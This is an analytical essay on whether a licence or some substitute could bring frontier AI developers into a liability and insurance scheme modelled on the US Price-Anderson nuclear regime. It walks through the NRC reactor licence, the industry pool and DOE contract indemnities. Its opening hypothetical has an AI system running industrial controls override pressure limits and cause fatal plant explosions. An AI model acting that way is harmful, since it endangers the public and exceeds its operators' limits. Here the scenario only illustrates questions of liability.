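# Licensing as the entry condition for nuclear-style liability coverage of frontier AI

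## What nuclear-style channelling is, and why it starts with a licence

Liability channelling is a legal arrangement that places the cost of an accident on one party and its insurance, whoever else contributed to it. It developed alongside civilian nuclear power in the 1950s. In the United States it rests on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which gives nuclear firms pooled insurance, federal support and a cap on their liability. Several writers on AI policy now want something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A reactor operator enters the nuclear scheme by holding a federal licence. Frontier developers hold no comparable licence, so a similar scheme for them needs some other legal fact to serve as the entry condition.

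A hypothetical accident shows why the idea appeals. A developer trains a model and offers it through a cloud company's servers. A small software firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further on specialised data) to run industrial control systems, and a chemical company uses it in its plants. The system overrides a set of pressure limits, two plants explode, and the neighbouring towns suffer $4 billion in deaths, injuries and property damage. The neighbours have plausible claims against all four firms. The chemical company let the system act without review, the software firm's fine-tuning may have weakened the model's safeguards, the cloud company provided the system's connections, and the developer released a model that could fail this way. The four firms will spend years blaming one another. Nothing on this scale has happened yet. A November note from the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic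 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), reports no damage above $1 billion from the incidents that leading AI laboratories have recently disclosed.

Winning in court might not get the neighbours paid. OpenAI reportedly has roughly $300 million of insurance, less than a tenth of the imagined loss, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. A large developer can pay something from its own funds, as Anthropic agreed to do with a $1.5 billion settlement, but the small software firm would go bankrupt at once. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it is too poor to pay the damages a court might award, and so has little to fear from losing. The chemical company may have little cover either. According to CSIS, state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude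 AI damage from corporate policies, and specialist AI policies stop at $25–50 million per customer. Thousands of unrelated businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could harm them all, and an insurer cannot spread a loss that hits all its customers at once.

### One payer, by law or by insurance

Channelling replaces the four-way dispute over who pays with a single payer, and it comes in two forms. Under legal channelling, victims can sue only the designated party. If that party is the developer, they have no claim against the chemical company, the software firm or the cloud company. Under economic channelling, victims can still sue all four and win against any of them, but the developer's coverage pays the judgment. The main international nuclear conventions use the legal form. The US Congress chose the economic form, which disturbed state injury law less: someone harmed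 by a reactor accident can sue the maker of a faulty valve, and the reactor operator's coverage pays.

Insurers have their own reason to prefer a single payer. If four firms each buy a $300 million policy against the same explosion, their insurers may owe $1.2 billion for one event, so each insurer limits the cover it offers on every policy. If one policy covers all four firms, the insurers can commit everything they are willing to lose to that policy. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It proposes making frontier developers strictly liable (liable whether or not they were careless), solely liable, and liable only up to a cap, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Sole liability reduces litigation and the insurers' total exposure, which lowers premiums and frees more money for cover.

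Trout presents this as a mirror of the nuclear precedent, but it does not match it exactly. Sole liability is legal channelling, which US nuclear law does not use. More importantly, nuclear law puts the cost on the operator, the firm that runs the plant, and protects the companies that designed and built the reactor. Trout puts the cost on the developer, whose position looks more like the reactor designer's, and protects the firm that ran the system. The justification is that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know far more about them than users do. That seems right for a failure the chemical company could not have foreseen, but much less so if the software firm stripped out the model's safeguards.

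### Why Congress passed the 1957 Act

In 1957 the licensee was the obvious choice for the designated party, because Congress had created the licence three years earlier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear plants and let private companies apply to run them. Utilities hesitated because insurers would offer only $60 million of cover, and a bad accident could bankrupt any utility that a court held responsible. The Price-Anderson Act removed that obstacle. Operators had to buy all the insurance on the market, the government added an indemnity (a promise to pay another party's liability) of up to $500 million, and nobody owed anything beyond the total. Congress expected to need the arrangement for only ten years, after which a record of safe operation would bring in private insurers. It has renewed the Act ever since, most recently in 2024, through 2045.

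For large reactors, the scheme now has three layers. The operator's own insurance pays first. The second layer is an industry pool, which Congress added in 1975. Each operator owes the pool a retrospective premium, a payment due only if the damage from one member's accident exceeds that member's own insurance, so a utility in Ohio may have to pay for an accident in Georgia. The last layer is the government. For these reactors, Congress has replaced the original indemnity with a commitment to do whatever it judges necessary to compensate the public, with no set amount.

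### What the licence adds

A scheme of this kind needs a defined set of members. The licence identifies them in advance by naming an operator and a reactor, so nobody has to argue after an accident about whether the firm was in the scheme.

Licensing also makes the insurance requirement enforceable. Congress made financial protection, meaning insurance or other proof of ability to pay, a condition of the reactor licence, so an operator that lets it lapse breaches its licence. Without a licence, a duty to insure depends on fines, which have the least effect on firms that are already judgment-proof. Compulsory cover also adds inspections, because nuclear insurers send their own engineers into plants. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly, since catastrophes are too rare for them to set prices from past claims.

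The pool's retrospective premiums fall due just after a disaster, when every member would rather have left. The licence addresses this by fixing in advance who must pay, and an operator cannot resign from the pool while it runs a large reactor.

Last, the licence gives the government something to withdraw, and the Supreme Court relied on this when it upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* in 1978. The challengers had argued that a ceiling on liability would make utilities careless. The Court answered that the ceiling left the licensing review as rigorous as before, and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest damage in an accident. Neither answer applies easily to AI, because frontier developers do not go through a licensing review and a developer whose model wrecks a customer's plant does not lose a plant of its own.

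Trout answers the carelessness objection by pointing out that liability always has a ceiling in practice, because a bankrupt firm pays no more than it owns. A cap set well above the developer's worth, together with compulsory insurance, therefore raises the developer's cost. (Trout doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers any more careful; it would just discourage the activity.) This reply works only if somebody can compel developers to insure, and nuclear law does that through the licence.

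### Registration, licensing, chartering and approval of a model

People in the AI debate use "licensing" to mean several things. Strictly, it is a duty to obtain permission before operating, which the authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. Registration only requires operators to give the authorities their name and details. A legislature could use a register to identify the members of a scheme, require them to carry insurance and pay into a pool, and fine those who don't, but the authority would have no permission to revoke.

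Chartering gives the authority more control over the company. The authority approves the firm's right to exist as that kind of business and sets terms for its ownership and board, as with national banks. Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), describes a plan along these lines from the Democratic congresswoman. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, with reapproval every ten years. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. The plan is a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. It does not define "AI company", a definition a coverage scheme would need first.

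Pre-release approval applies to one model. Jayapal's plan makes it a separate step for high-risk systems. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also separate the two steps, requiring government authorisation for the company and then approval of each qualifying model before deployment. Approval of a model does not show that its developer can pay for an accident. It can also come too late, since a model may do damage while its developer is still testing it.

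Even careful commentators blur different kinds of permission. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework by pointing to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, all of which must meet public terms before doing business. But a bank holds a charter, a drug maker needs approval for each drug, and a reactor operator holds a licence that covers both the operator and a particular machine on a particular site. An AI regulator would have to license developers and models separately, since one developer may release several models in a year.

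OpenAI wants compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported in June, but that would not by itself require developers to obtain permission. Some proposals would regulate those who check AI systems, without making the developer a licensee. CSIS wants governments to license the independent organisations that would verify AI systems, while Anthropic's draft bill, according to Baker Botts, would have outside evaluators register with the Department of Commerce.

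### Whether a US licence exists

As of December 2026, the US has no federal licence for building frontier models. The most relevant order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It asks developers to voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, with a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that under section 3 nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. A law-firm commentary, National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), calls this an explicit prohibition on licensing. That slightly overstates the clause, which stops agencies from reading a licensing power into the order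 but leaves Congress free to create one.

Congress has not done so. By mid-October it had yet to pass any federal AI law, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A prominent House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The latest federal step is a 3 December meeting about the voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they set deadlines of the end of the year for an external auditor and the end of January for minimum standards for internal controls. They also aim to have a review by independent board members by the end of January. These are commitments by the companies rather than conditions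 of a licence, so a company that misses a date would not lose permission to do anything.

Conner (2026) makes a serious counter-argument in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calling the administration's system "de facto" model licensing. Events in June lend that some weight. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government therefore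 has some means of halting a model even though the US does not license frontier AI, a distinction missed by Common Dreams' October opinion piece, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which suggests it has none.

A power to interrupt access, though, gives a coverage scheme only one of the things a licence would. The June directive did not require insurance or create a list of members. Conner points out that the administration has not published its framework, so even which models it covers is unclear. An insurer could not write a policy on that basis, and a court could not determine who owed a retrospective premium.

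### Three questions for any substitute

Nuclear, anti-terrorism, shipping and space-launch law each bring firms into a liability regime in a different way. Three questions show the differences that matter for AI.

- **Is coverage opt-in or mandatory?** A voluntary scheme needs no power to compel anyone, and a ceiling on liability may be attraction enough. The danger is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest firms to join a voluntary insurance scheme and the safest to stay out. Trout adds a second worry: the developers that get furthest ahead are probably those that most underestimate the risk, and they would see the least reason to buy cover.
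- **Does it reach foreign developers?** A reactor stands on US soil, where an inspector can find it. A model can run on a server abroad, or users can download it. Chinese open models trail the American ones by a modest margin and cost far less, The Decoder observes, so the case is not marginal. If a scheme leaves these developers out, the pool pays nothing to the people their models harm, and American members carry a cost that their rivals escape. If it takes them in, somebody has to collect from firms that may have no assets in the country.
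- **What happens to firms below the covered threshold**, the size, compute, spending or revenue above which a firm falls under the regime? The software firm in the chemical-plant accident would fall below any line drawn around frontier developers. Economic channelling would still protect it there, because the developer's coverage pays for everyone who contributed. Suppose instead that the firm had built its system on a free model from a developer outside the scheme. No member's coverage would then stand behind the accident, and the neighbours would be back to suing a company that cannot pay.

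## The power reactor licence

Vogtle Unit 4, in Georgia, is one of the newest large reactors in the United States, with a capacity of roughly 1,100 megawatts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, issued its combined licence on 10 February 2012. A combined licence lets the holder build a plant and then run it once the NRC has checked the finished work. The NRC lists five holders: the operator, Southern Nuclear Operating Company, and the plant's four owners, Georgia Power, Oglethorpe Power, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia and the City of Dalton. Following this reactor from its application to an imagined accident shows what the licence does for the liability scheme and which parts of the scheme could work without it.

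### Insurance as a condition

In section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, Congress required every reactor licence to include a condition that the licensee "have and maintain financial protection". The NRC can decide case by case whether to impose this condition on some licences to handle nuclear material, but it has no such discretion over reactors. Vogtle's owners could not have chosen to run the plant uninsured, or to stay out of the scheme and face claims in state court.

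Congress requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much insurance as private insurers will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, rather than a fixed dollar amount. When the amount available rose from $450 million to $500 million, the NRC changed its rule without asking for public comment, because the law gave it no discretion over the adjustment. The requirement works because insurers are willing to sell a large policy. The same rule for AI would require developers to buy only the small policies that specialist insurers now sell.

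The applicant then has to prove that it has the cover. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, it can file a copy of its policy with a certificate from the insurers, or show that it has enough money of its own by filing three years of annual accounts and an accountant's opinion on them. If the NRC accepts the proof, it records its approval in a provision of the licence. The licensee then needs written permission to swap one kind of protection for another, and must show the NRC a renewal or replacement at least 30 days before a policy ends.

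The required amount depends on the stage the plant has reached. The holder of a combined licence needs only $1 million of protection while fuel is stored beside an unfinished reactor. The full amount applies once the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the criteria in its licence. This makes sense for a reactor because fresh fuel in a storage rack can do little harm. The same pattern would be inadequate for frontier AI, because a model in testing may already be able to break into other companies' computers, and a nominal sum before release would leave that risk uncovered.

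### The agreement with the government

The licensee also signs an indemnity agreement with the NRC, which Congress allowed the agency to make a further condition of the licence. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the standard text, titled *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*. It ends with blanks for the licensee's name, the amount of protection, the licence number, the location of the plant, the insurance policy numbers and the starting date. For a plant with a combined licence, the agreement starts when the holder gains authority to store fuel on site or when the NRC clears the plant to operate, whichever comes first.

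Despite its name, the agreement promises a large reactor no federal indemnity. The government owes at most $560 million minus the protection that the licensee must carry. Vogtle's required protection is a $500 million policy plus the whole industry pool, which together exceed $560 million, so the government owes nothing. The formula still matters for reactors under 100 megawatts, which are outside the pool. For a plant like Vogtle, the agreement mostly imposes obligations on the licensee.

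The licence requires the licensee to give up some defences. If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a legal category for serious accidents, the licensee cannot argue that it took proper care, that the victim was careless or that somebody else's unforeseeable act was to blame. It also cannot claim the immunity from lawsuits that public bodies often have, which matters at Vogtle because a city is one of the owners. It cannot argue that a claim came too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The result is close to strict liability, which Congress achieved through a contract attached to a licence, without rewriting the injury law of fifty states.

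The agreement also outlasts the licence. A licensee must keep its insurance until it has removed all the radioactive material from the site or the NRC lets it stop, even if the NRC revokes the licence. A frontier developer could end a similar duty for a model on its own servers by deleting the model. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could not end the duty this way, because it could not delete other people's copies.

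Finally, the licensee promises in advance to sign whatever amendments later laws and NRC rules require. In 2005 Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium from $63 million to $95.8 million per reactor, before adjustments for inflation. Every operator in the pool had to accept the increase, whereas members of a voluntary pool could have left.

### What each reactor owes

Inflation has since raised the maximum premium to $158,026,000 per reactor for any one accident, of which the operator owes no more than $24,714,000 in a calendar year. Operators owe the same share for every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, regardless of its size or age, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). As of July 2025, NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counted 95 reactors in the pool, made up of 94 operating reactors and San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which shut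 down in 1992 but still takes part.

The money available for an accident at Vogtle comes from the site's own insurance, the 95 premiums and a possible surcharge of 5 percent on each premium.

| Layer | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | one policy | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158,026,000 | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge, if claims and legal costs exceed the first two layers | 95 × $7,901,300 | $0.75 billion |
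| Total | | $16.26 billion |

The NRC's headline figure of "more than $16 billion" therefore includes the surcharge. Without it the total is about $15.5 billion.

Each site has one insurance policy, but its owners owe pool premiums for every reactor. Vogtle has four reactors, so its owners would owe four premiums, or $632 million, if the pool had to pay out in full. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of insurance companies, is the only seller of the policy. ANI's *Insurance* describes a single lifetime limit of $500 million per site, so one bad accident could use it up for good. The licensee must then try to restore the cover, and after ninety days the NRC can order it to provide protection in some other form. The policy is cheap for the amount it covers, at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.

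For a large reactor, the limit on liability is the sum of these layers, so it depends on how many members the pool has. Each reactor that leaves reduces the money available to victims of a future accident by about $158 million. This would make the scheme difficult to copy in a small industry. The White House accord on AI has six company signatories, and six members would each have to commit about $2.5 billion to match the nuclear premiums.

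Congress extended the scheme in March 2024, moving the expiry date from the end of 2025 to 31 December 2065. The date is a deadline for joining, so a reactor that has its licence or construction permit by then stays in the scheme for the rest of its life, even if Congress never renews the law.

### An accident at Vogtle

Suppose a valve sticks at Unit 4, radioactive material escapes, and people nearby suffer $4 billion in injuries and damage, the same as in the chemical-plant accident. The NRC or any defendant can have all the lawsuits, wherever they were filed, moved to the federal court in the district where the accident happened. ANI's policy pays the first $500 million. The remaining $3.5 billion is split equally among 95 reactors, including Unit 4, at about $36.8 million each.

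Because of the yearly limit, the pool can collect only about $2.35 billion in the first calendar year and must wait until the second for the other $1.15 billion. If valid claims exceed the year's premiums, the NRC must ask Congress for the difference or, if Congress has approved it in advance, borrow from the Treasury. The industry repays the advance with interest through later premiums, so the government is mostly a lender. After an accident big enough to exhaust the pool, collection would run into a seventh year.

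Congress decides how to handle damage above the limit. The President must send it a plan for compensating the remaining victims within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit. Congress has kept the right to pay for such a plan with a special tax on licensees, so the licences also identify who would be taxed. In the meantime, the court must approve any payment beyond 15 percent of the limit, so that the first claimants don't drain the fund.

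### "Person indemnified"

The firm that made the valve has no reactor licence and has signed nothing with the NRC, but the indemnity agreement still covers it. The agreement defines a "person indemnified" as the licensee "and any other person who may be liable for public liability". Public liability is, roughly, legal responsibility for harm to the public from a nuclear accident. The agreement contains no list of approved suppliers. It covers anyone who could face such a claim, including the valve maker, the engineering firm that designed the cooling system, a maintenance contractor or a truck driver who damaged a pipe, regardless of nationality.

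In the Vogtle accident, people living nearby could sue the valve maker, and a jury could find it responsible for the entire $4 billion, but the site's insurance and the pool would pay. The valve maker would also benefit from the limit, because Congress capped the combined liability of all persons indemnified. This is economic channelling, because the valve maker remains a defendant.

In exchange for this protection, the licensee waives defences "on behalf of itself and other persons indemnified", so the valve maker loses the right to argue that it was careful, under a contract it never saw. The waiver applies only to claims within the cover and the limit, but a supplier worried about its reputation might still care about losing these defences.

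One licence can cover so many firms because it identifies a particular reactor at a particular place. Physical facts then determine the scope of cover. Cover applies to harm from radioactive material used in or produced by that reactor, at that location or in transit, and extends to anyone liable for that harm. There is therefore no need to specify in advance who belongs to the supply chain.

An AI version could work the same way if the law identified the model. Harm from the model would be the covered event, and the cloud company, the software firm and the chemical company would all be persons indemnified. Deciding what counts as the same model would be hard. Radioactive material from Vogtle is still from Vogtle after a truck has carried it to another state, but the software firm's fine-tuned version may differ from the original in exactly the respect that caused the explosion. If the law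 treats every modified version as the original, the developer's insurance pays for changes the developer could not see. If it excludes some versions, a firm could accidentally lose its cover with a few hours of extra training.

The agreement also excludes damage to the plant itself and to other property used with it on the site, as well as workers' compensation claims by people employed there. An equivalent scheme would cover the chemical company's neighbours, but the company could not recover the cost of its own two plants.

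Suppliers have few alternatives to the operator's cover. According to the NRC, all other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. These exclusions are tolerable only because every licensed power reactor has a policy written to cover such accidents. ANI designed its policy to fit closely with the standard nuclear exclusion. Insurers have also written exclusions for AI, but no comparable policy covers what they exclude.

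### Japanese lenders

The definition of a person indemnified is broad, but in 2026 the Japanese side of a $40 billion reactor project in the United States still feared that its lenders might be liable for a meltdown. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and in March its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, agreed that part of the money would help build small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. The *Financial Times* reported on 23 July that the project had stalled. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026) reproduces part of the story.

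Four people familiar with the talks told the newspaper that the US Commerce Department had given verbal assurances that neither the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation nor the other Japanese institutions would take on any liability. A person close to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Lutnick had personally made the same promise. Nobody had put the promise in a legal document, which the sources thought could take months or years.

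If a court held a lender responsible for an accident at a licensed reactor, the lender would be a person "who may be liable for public liability", and the reactor's insurance and the pool would pay. But the lender could still spend years as a defendant in an American court. It would also depend on the cover being in place and on American judges reading the definition broadly, and its own lawyers may not want to certify either point.

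Since 1988, Congress has expressly protected lessors, the companies that own a reactor and lease it to an operator. They are not liable for an accident just because they own the reactor, unless they actually possess and control it. Section 170 has no matching protection for lenders. A lawyer could argue that lenders never needed one, since they do not own the reactor. A more cautious lawyer could reply that Congress knew how to exempt financiers and exempted only lessors.

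The commerce secretary cannot legally settle this with a promise, because the indemnity agreement is between the licensee and the NRC, and the limit on liability is set by an act of Congress. A contract under which someone else agreed to repay the banks' losses might satisfy Japan, but only Congress could give lenders the protection that lessors have. The big cloud companies that have invested in frontier developers would be in a similar position under an AI scheme that copied the American model, and would probably ask to be exempted by name before it passed.

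### When a licensee does not pay

Operators owe the retrospective premium only after an accident, so the NRC checks every year that each operator could pay it. When the NRC issues the licence, and on each anniversary of the indemnity agreement, the operator must file evidence of a guarantee for each large reactor. The guarantee can be a surety bond, a letter of credit, a standing loan arrangement or government securities held in escrow. The operator can instead file a certified financial statement showing that it has the cash in reserve or could raise it within three months from what remains after expenses, taxes, interest and dividends. Utilities with steady income from customers can meet the cash-flow test fairly easily, but an AI company that spends more than it earns could not, and would need a reserve or a bank willing to guarantee payment.

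If an operator tells the insurers after an accident that it won't pay its premium, the NRC immediately demands its financial statements. The NRC can then pay the premium, so that the victims don't wait, and recover the money from the operator. The payment gives the government a lien, a legal claim on all the operator's property that lasts until the operator clears the debt or the debt becomes unenforceable. If the NRC decides that the operator can afford to repay and the operator has not done so 120 days after being told, the NRC moves to suspend its licence for 30 days. After that it can end the licence.

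Suspension can therefore put pressure on operators that can pay but refuse to. It is of little use against an operator that has run out of money, since closing the plant would stop the income that might repay the government. It also has no effect on San Onofre Unit 1, which generates no power. In those cases, victims depend on the annual guarantee and on the government's willingness to pay first.

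Most of these tools don't need a licence. Congress could require AI developers on a register to file a letter of credit every year, let an agency cover a missed payment, and give the government a lien on the developer's property, much as it does for unpaid taxes. The licence adds the power to stop a solvent company from operating. Congress could give a court or an agency that power directly, by letting it order a developer in default to stop offering its models. In substance, this would be a licence that every developer holds automatically until it loses it.

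The lien may recover little if the licensee is a subsidiary with few assets besides its share in a reactor, because the NRC's claim reaches only the licensee's property. Such subsidiaries are usually limited liability companies, because their owners then risk only what they put in. Vogtle has companies of this legal form. A later NRC amendment to the licence of the twin unit, Unit 3, names three with MEAG Power in their titles (MEAG is the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia).

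In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 limited liability companies owned 31 of the 103 plants then operating, and that the NRC held them to the same insurance requirements as other owners. ANI went further and required such companies to provide a letter in which a parent or other affiliate with enough assets agreed to pay the retrospective premiums if the company did not.

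ANI, a private insurer, had closed a gap left by the licensing authority, presumably because ANI has to collect the premiums. The same gap could easily arise in AI, where a developer could put each model, or the job of releasing it, into a separate company. An AI law would do better to require the parent's guarantee than to leave that to insurers.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the limit

Someone hurt at Vogtle cannot recover more than the scheme provides unless Congress votes for it. In the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power argued that this limit was unconstitutional, and in 1977 a federal court in North Carolina agreed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It held that the Act gave victims too little assurance of compensation and treated them worse than people hurt in other industrial accidents. The Supreme Court reversed in June 1978. Six justices joined the main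 opinion, and the other three agreed with the outcome but thought the case did not belong in federal court.

The Court gave several reasons, and they depend on licensing to different degrees. The main one was that the limit served a rational purpose. Private companies had told Congress that they would leave the nuclear business without a limit, and Congress wanted them to stay. Courts rarely second-guess an economic judgement of this kind. This reasoning depends on Congress wanting to encourage the industry, whether or not the industry is licensed. It might look weaker for AI, because frontier developers built their businesses without any limit. But Congress could offer a different purpose, such as making sure that victims get paid, and a court would probably accept it.

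The Court also held that victims had received a fair substitute for their old right to sue, though it left open whether the Constitution requires one. That right was worth only what the defendant could pay, and the Court thought that a utility or a component maker might run out of money early. In its place, victims had a $560 million fund and Congress's promise to do whatever else was necessary. Licensing matters here only because it helped make the fund credible. Operators could not run their plants without contributing, and the government backed the fund. An AI scheme that capped liability in return for voluntary contributions would be harder to defend as fair if its members could leave before their payments were due. A scheme that collected the money in advance would not need a licence to make the exchange fair.

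The Court relied directly on licensing only in answering the charge that a liability cap encourages carelessness, when it pointed to the NRC's review of applications. A court would probably not strike down a cap on AI liability just because AI has no such review, since the Constitution does not require Congress to choose the safest policy. The lack of review is a stronger argument in Congress, where a legislator who wanted a cap without licensing would have to say what else would keep developers careful. The legislator could point to outside evaluators or insurers' inspections, but neither can yet refuse permission to start, as the NRC can.

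## Department of Energy contracts

A nuclear firm can also enter the Price-Anderson scheme without a licence, through a contract with the Department of Energy. The Department owns the national laboratories and the sites that make nuclear weapons, and it pays private companies and universities to run most of them. In section 170(d) of the Atomic Energy Act, Congress told the Department to indemnify anyone whose work under a contract with it could harm the public through a nuclear accident, unless the NRC's scheme already covers that work. Some frontier developers work for the government, so this part of the nuclear scheme looks easiest to copy.

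### Who pays for a contractor's accident

A company that runs a national laboratory for the Department probably has no insurance against harm to neighbours from a radioactive release. The Department's purchasing rules, *Part 950—Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act*, normally neither require nor allow contractors to buy this cover, and the Department charges them no fee for the indemnity. If it does want a contractor to be insured, it reimburses the premium, which the contractor would otherwise add to its price.

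The Treasury would therefore owe the whole $4 billion. It has promised to cover up to $16.592 billion for an accident in the United States, according to the Federal Register's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023). That is close to the $16.26 billion available for an accident at Vogtle, but it does not depend on how many contractors there are. The Department adjusts the figure for inflation every five years, most recently from $13.7 billion. The combined liability of everyone responsible is limited to the same figure plus any insurance the Department requires.

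Until 1988 the Department could decide contract by contract whether to make this promise. Congress then made it compulsory. The Department now puts a standard clause, the *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2024), into every contract that carries the risk. The cover applies even if an official forgets to include the clause, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023). The Department can also commit the money before Congress appropriates it, which federal agencies usually cannot do.

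The contractor must copy the clause into any subcontract that carries the same risk. Inside the United States, the Act also covers anyone else who may be liable, as it does at a licensed reactor. At the 1957 Senate hearings, the example was an airline that neglects an engine, causing a plane to crash into a reactor. The indemnity would pay the victims even though the airline has no connection with the Department. It would also pay if the contractor had caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

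The Department of Energy's indemnity is smaller for accidents abroad than for domestic ones, and it protects fewer people. It covers contractors, subcontractors and others whose liability comes from work under the contract, so it would not cover a careless airline. When the Department reported to Congress in 2023, the foreign coverage also applied only to work with nuclear material that the United States owned, and the Department asked for broader coverage. In March 2024 Congress raised the limit for a foreign accident from $500 million to $2 billion. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the increase came from the spending law that extended the whole scheme to 2065, not from the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear law that Congress passed later that year.

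### Fines and contract terms

The indemnity frees a contractor from several pressures that a licensed operator faces. No insurer sends engineers to inspect its site, and it owes nothing to a pool. Courts cannot award punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government has promised to pay. The Department cannot threaten to withdraw the indemnity, which continues after the contractor breaches the contract, the contract ends or the company ceases to exist. This protects victims, but it also lets a careless contractor keep its cover.

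The 1988 law that made the indemnity compulsory also created civil penalties for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers that break the Department's nuclear safety rules. The Department can impose them without waiting for an accident. Directors, officers and employees can face criminal prosecution for knowingly and wilfully breaking the rules if the violation caused a nuclear accident, or would have caused one if nobody had noticed it.

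The penalties are weaker for nonprofit contractors, including universities, because their fines cannot exceed the fees they earn under the contract in a year. Congress set this cap in 2005. Before that, it exempted seven named organisations from the penalties altogether.

The Department also has influence as the customer. It can write safety duties into the contract, inspect the contractor's records, and give the next contract to somebody else. After an accident, it can take over the contractor's defence in court and insist on approving any settlement it would have to pay for. A regulator doesn't normally have these powers. But they work best on a company that wants to keep the Department's business, and the Department's interest in safety can conflict with its interest in getting the work finished. Congress separated those interests in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission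 and gave the licensing of commercial reactors to the NRC.

### Test reactors without an NRC licence

A pilot programme now opens the contract route to privately owned reactors. President Trump ordered it in May 2025, and the Department began accepting applications on 18 June. Patel (2025) explains in *DOE Pilot Program Targets Three Nuclear Test Reactors for 2026 Criticality* that reactors built "under contract with and for the account of" the Department do not need an NRC licence. The Department had mostly used this exemption at its own laboratories, and the programme extends it to privately controlled sites. Developers pay for design, construction, operation and decommissioning, while the Department pays only for its own reviews.

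In August 2025 the Department chose 11 projects from ten companies, which Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* lists. It wanted three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, on 4 June, at Idaho National Laboratory. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed later that month, as World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) reported, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced a fourth success, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X, by the deadline. The tests ran at essentially zero power, so the reactors have not yet produced electricity. Antares expects to start generating it by late 2027, according to KSAT's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026).

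If one of these pilot reactors has an accident, the government probably has to pay. This is uncertain because the companies sign an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement outside the usual purchasing rules. The American Nuclear Society's *Standard Nuclear executes OTA with DOE* describes it as not a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, but Section 170(d) covers work under "a contract". Read literally, these would leave the reactors without an indemnity.

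The Department's own reading is much broader. Its 2023 report counted as a contract any arrangement that is contractual in nature and brings the Department a direct benefit. There is also an argument from consistency that seems to me hard to get around. The exemption from licensing depends on the word "contract" too, so either the agreement is a contract and the Department must indemnify the reactor, or it isn't and the reactor should have an NRC licence.

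The executive order, as quoted in the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025), claims power over reactors under the Department's "sufficient control" and treats contracts as only one example. A reactor under such control but without a contract could be exempt from licensing and also have no indemnity.

If the indemnity does apply, it is generous. Antares was founded in 2023 and has raised more than $140 million, according to Power Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026). The indemnity would cover more than a hundred times that amount, and Antares would owe nothing for anyone else's accident. The neighbours would be far better protected than if they had to sue a young company. But the usual argument for a free indemnity is that the government is buying the work, and that argument is weaker when a company is testing its own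 product.

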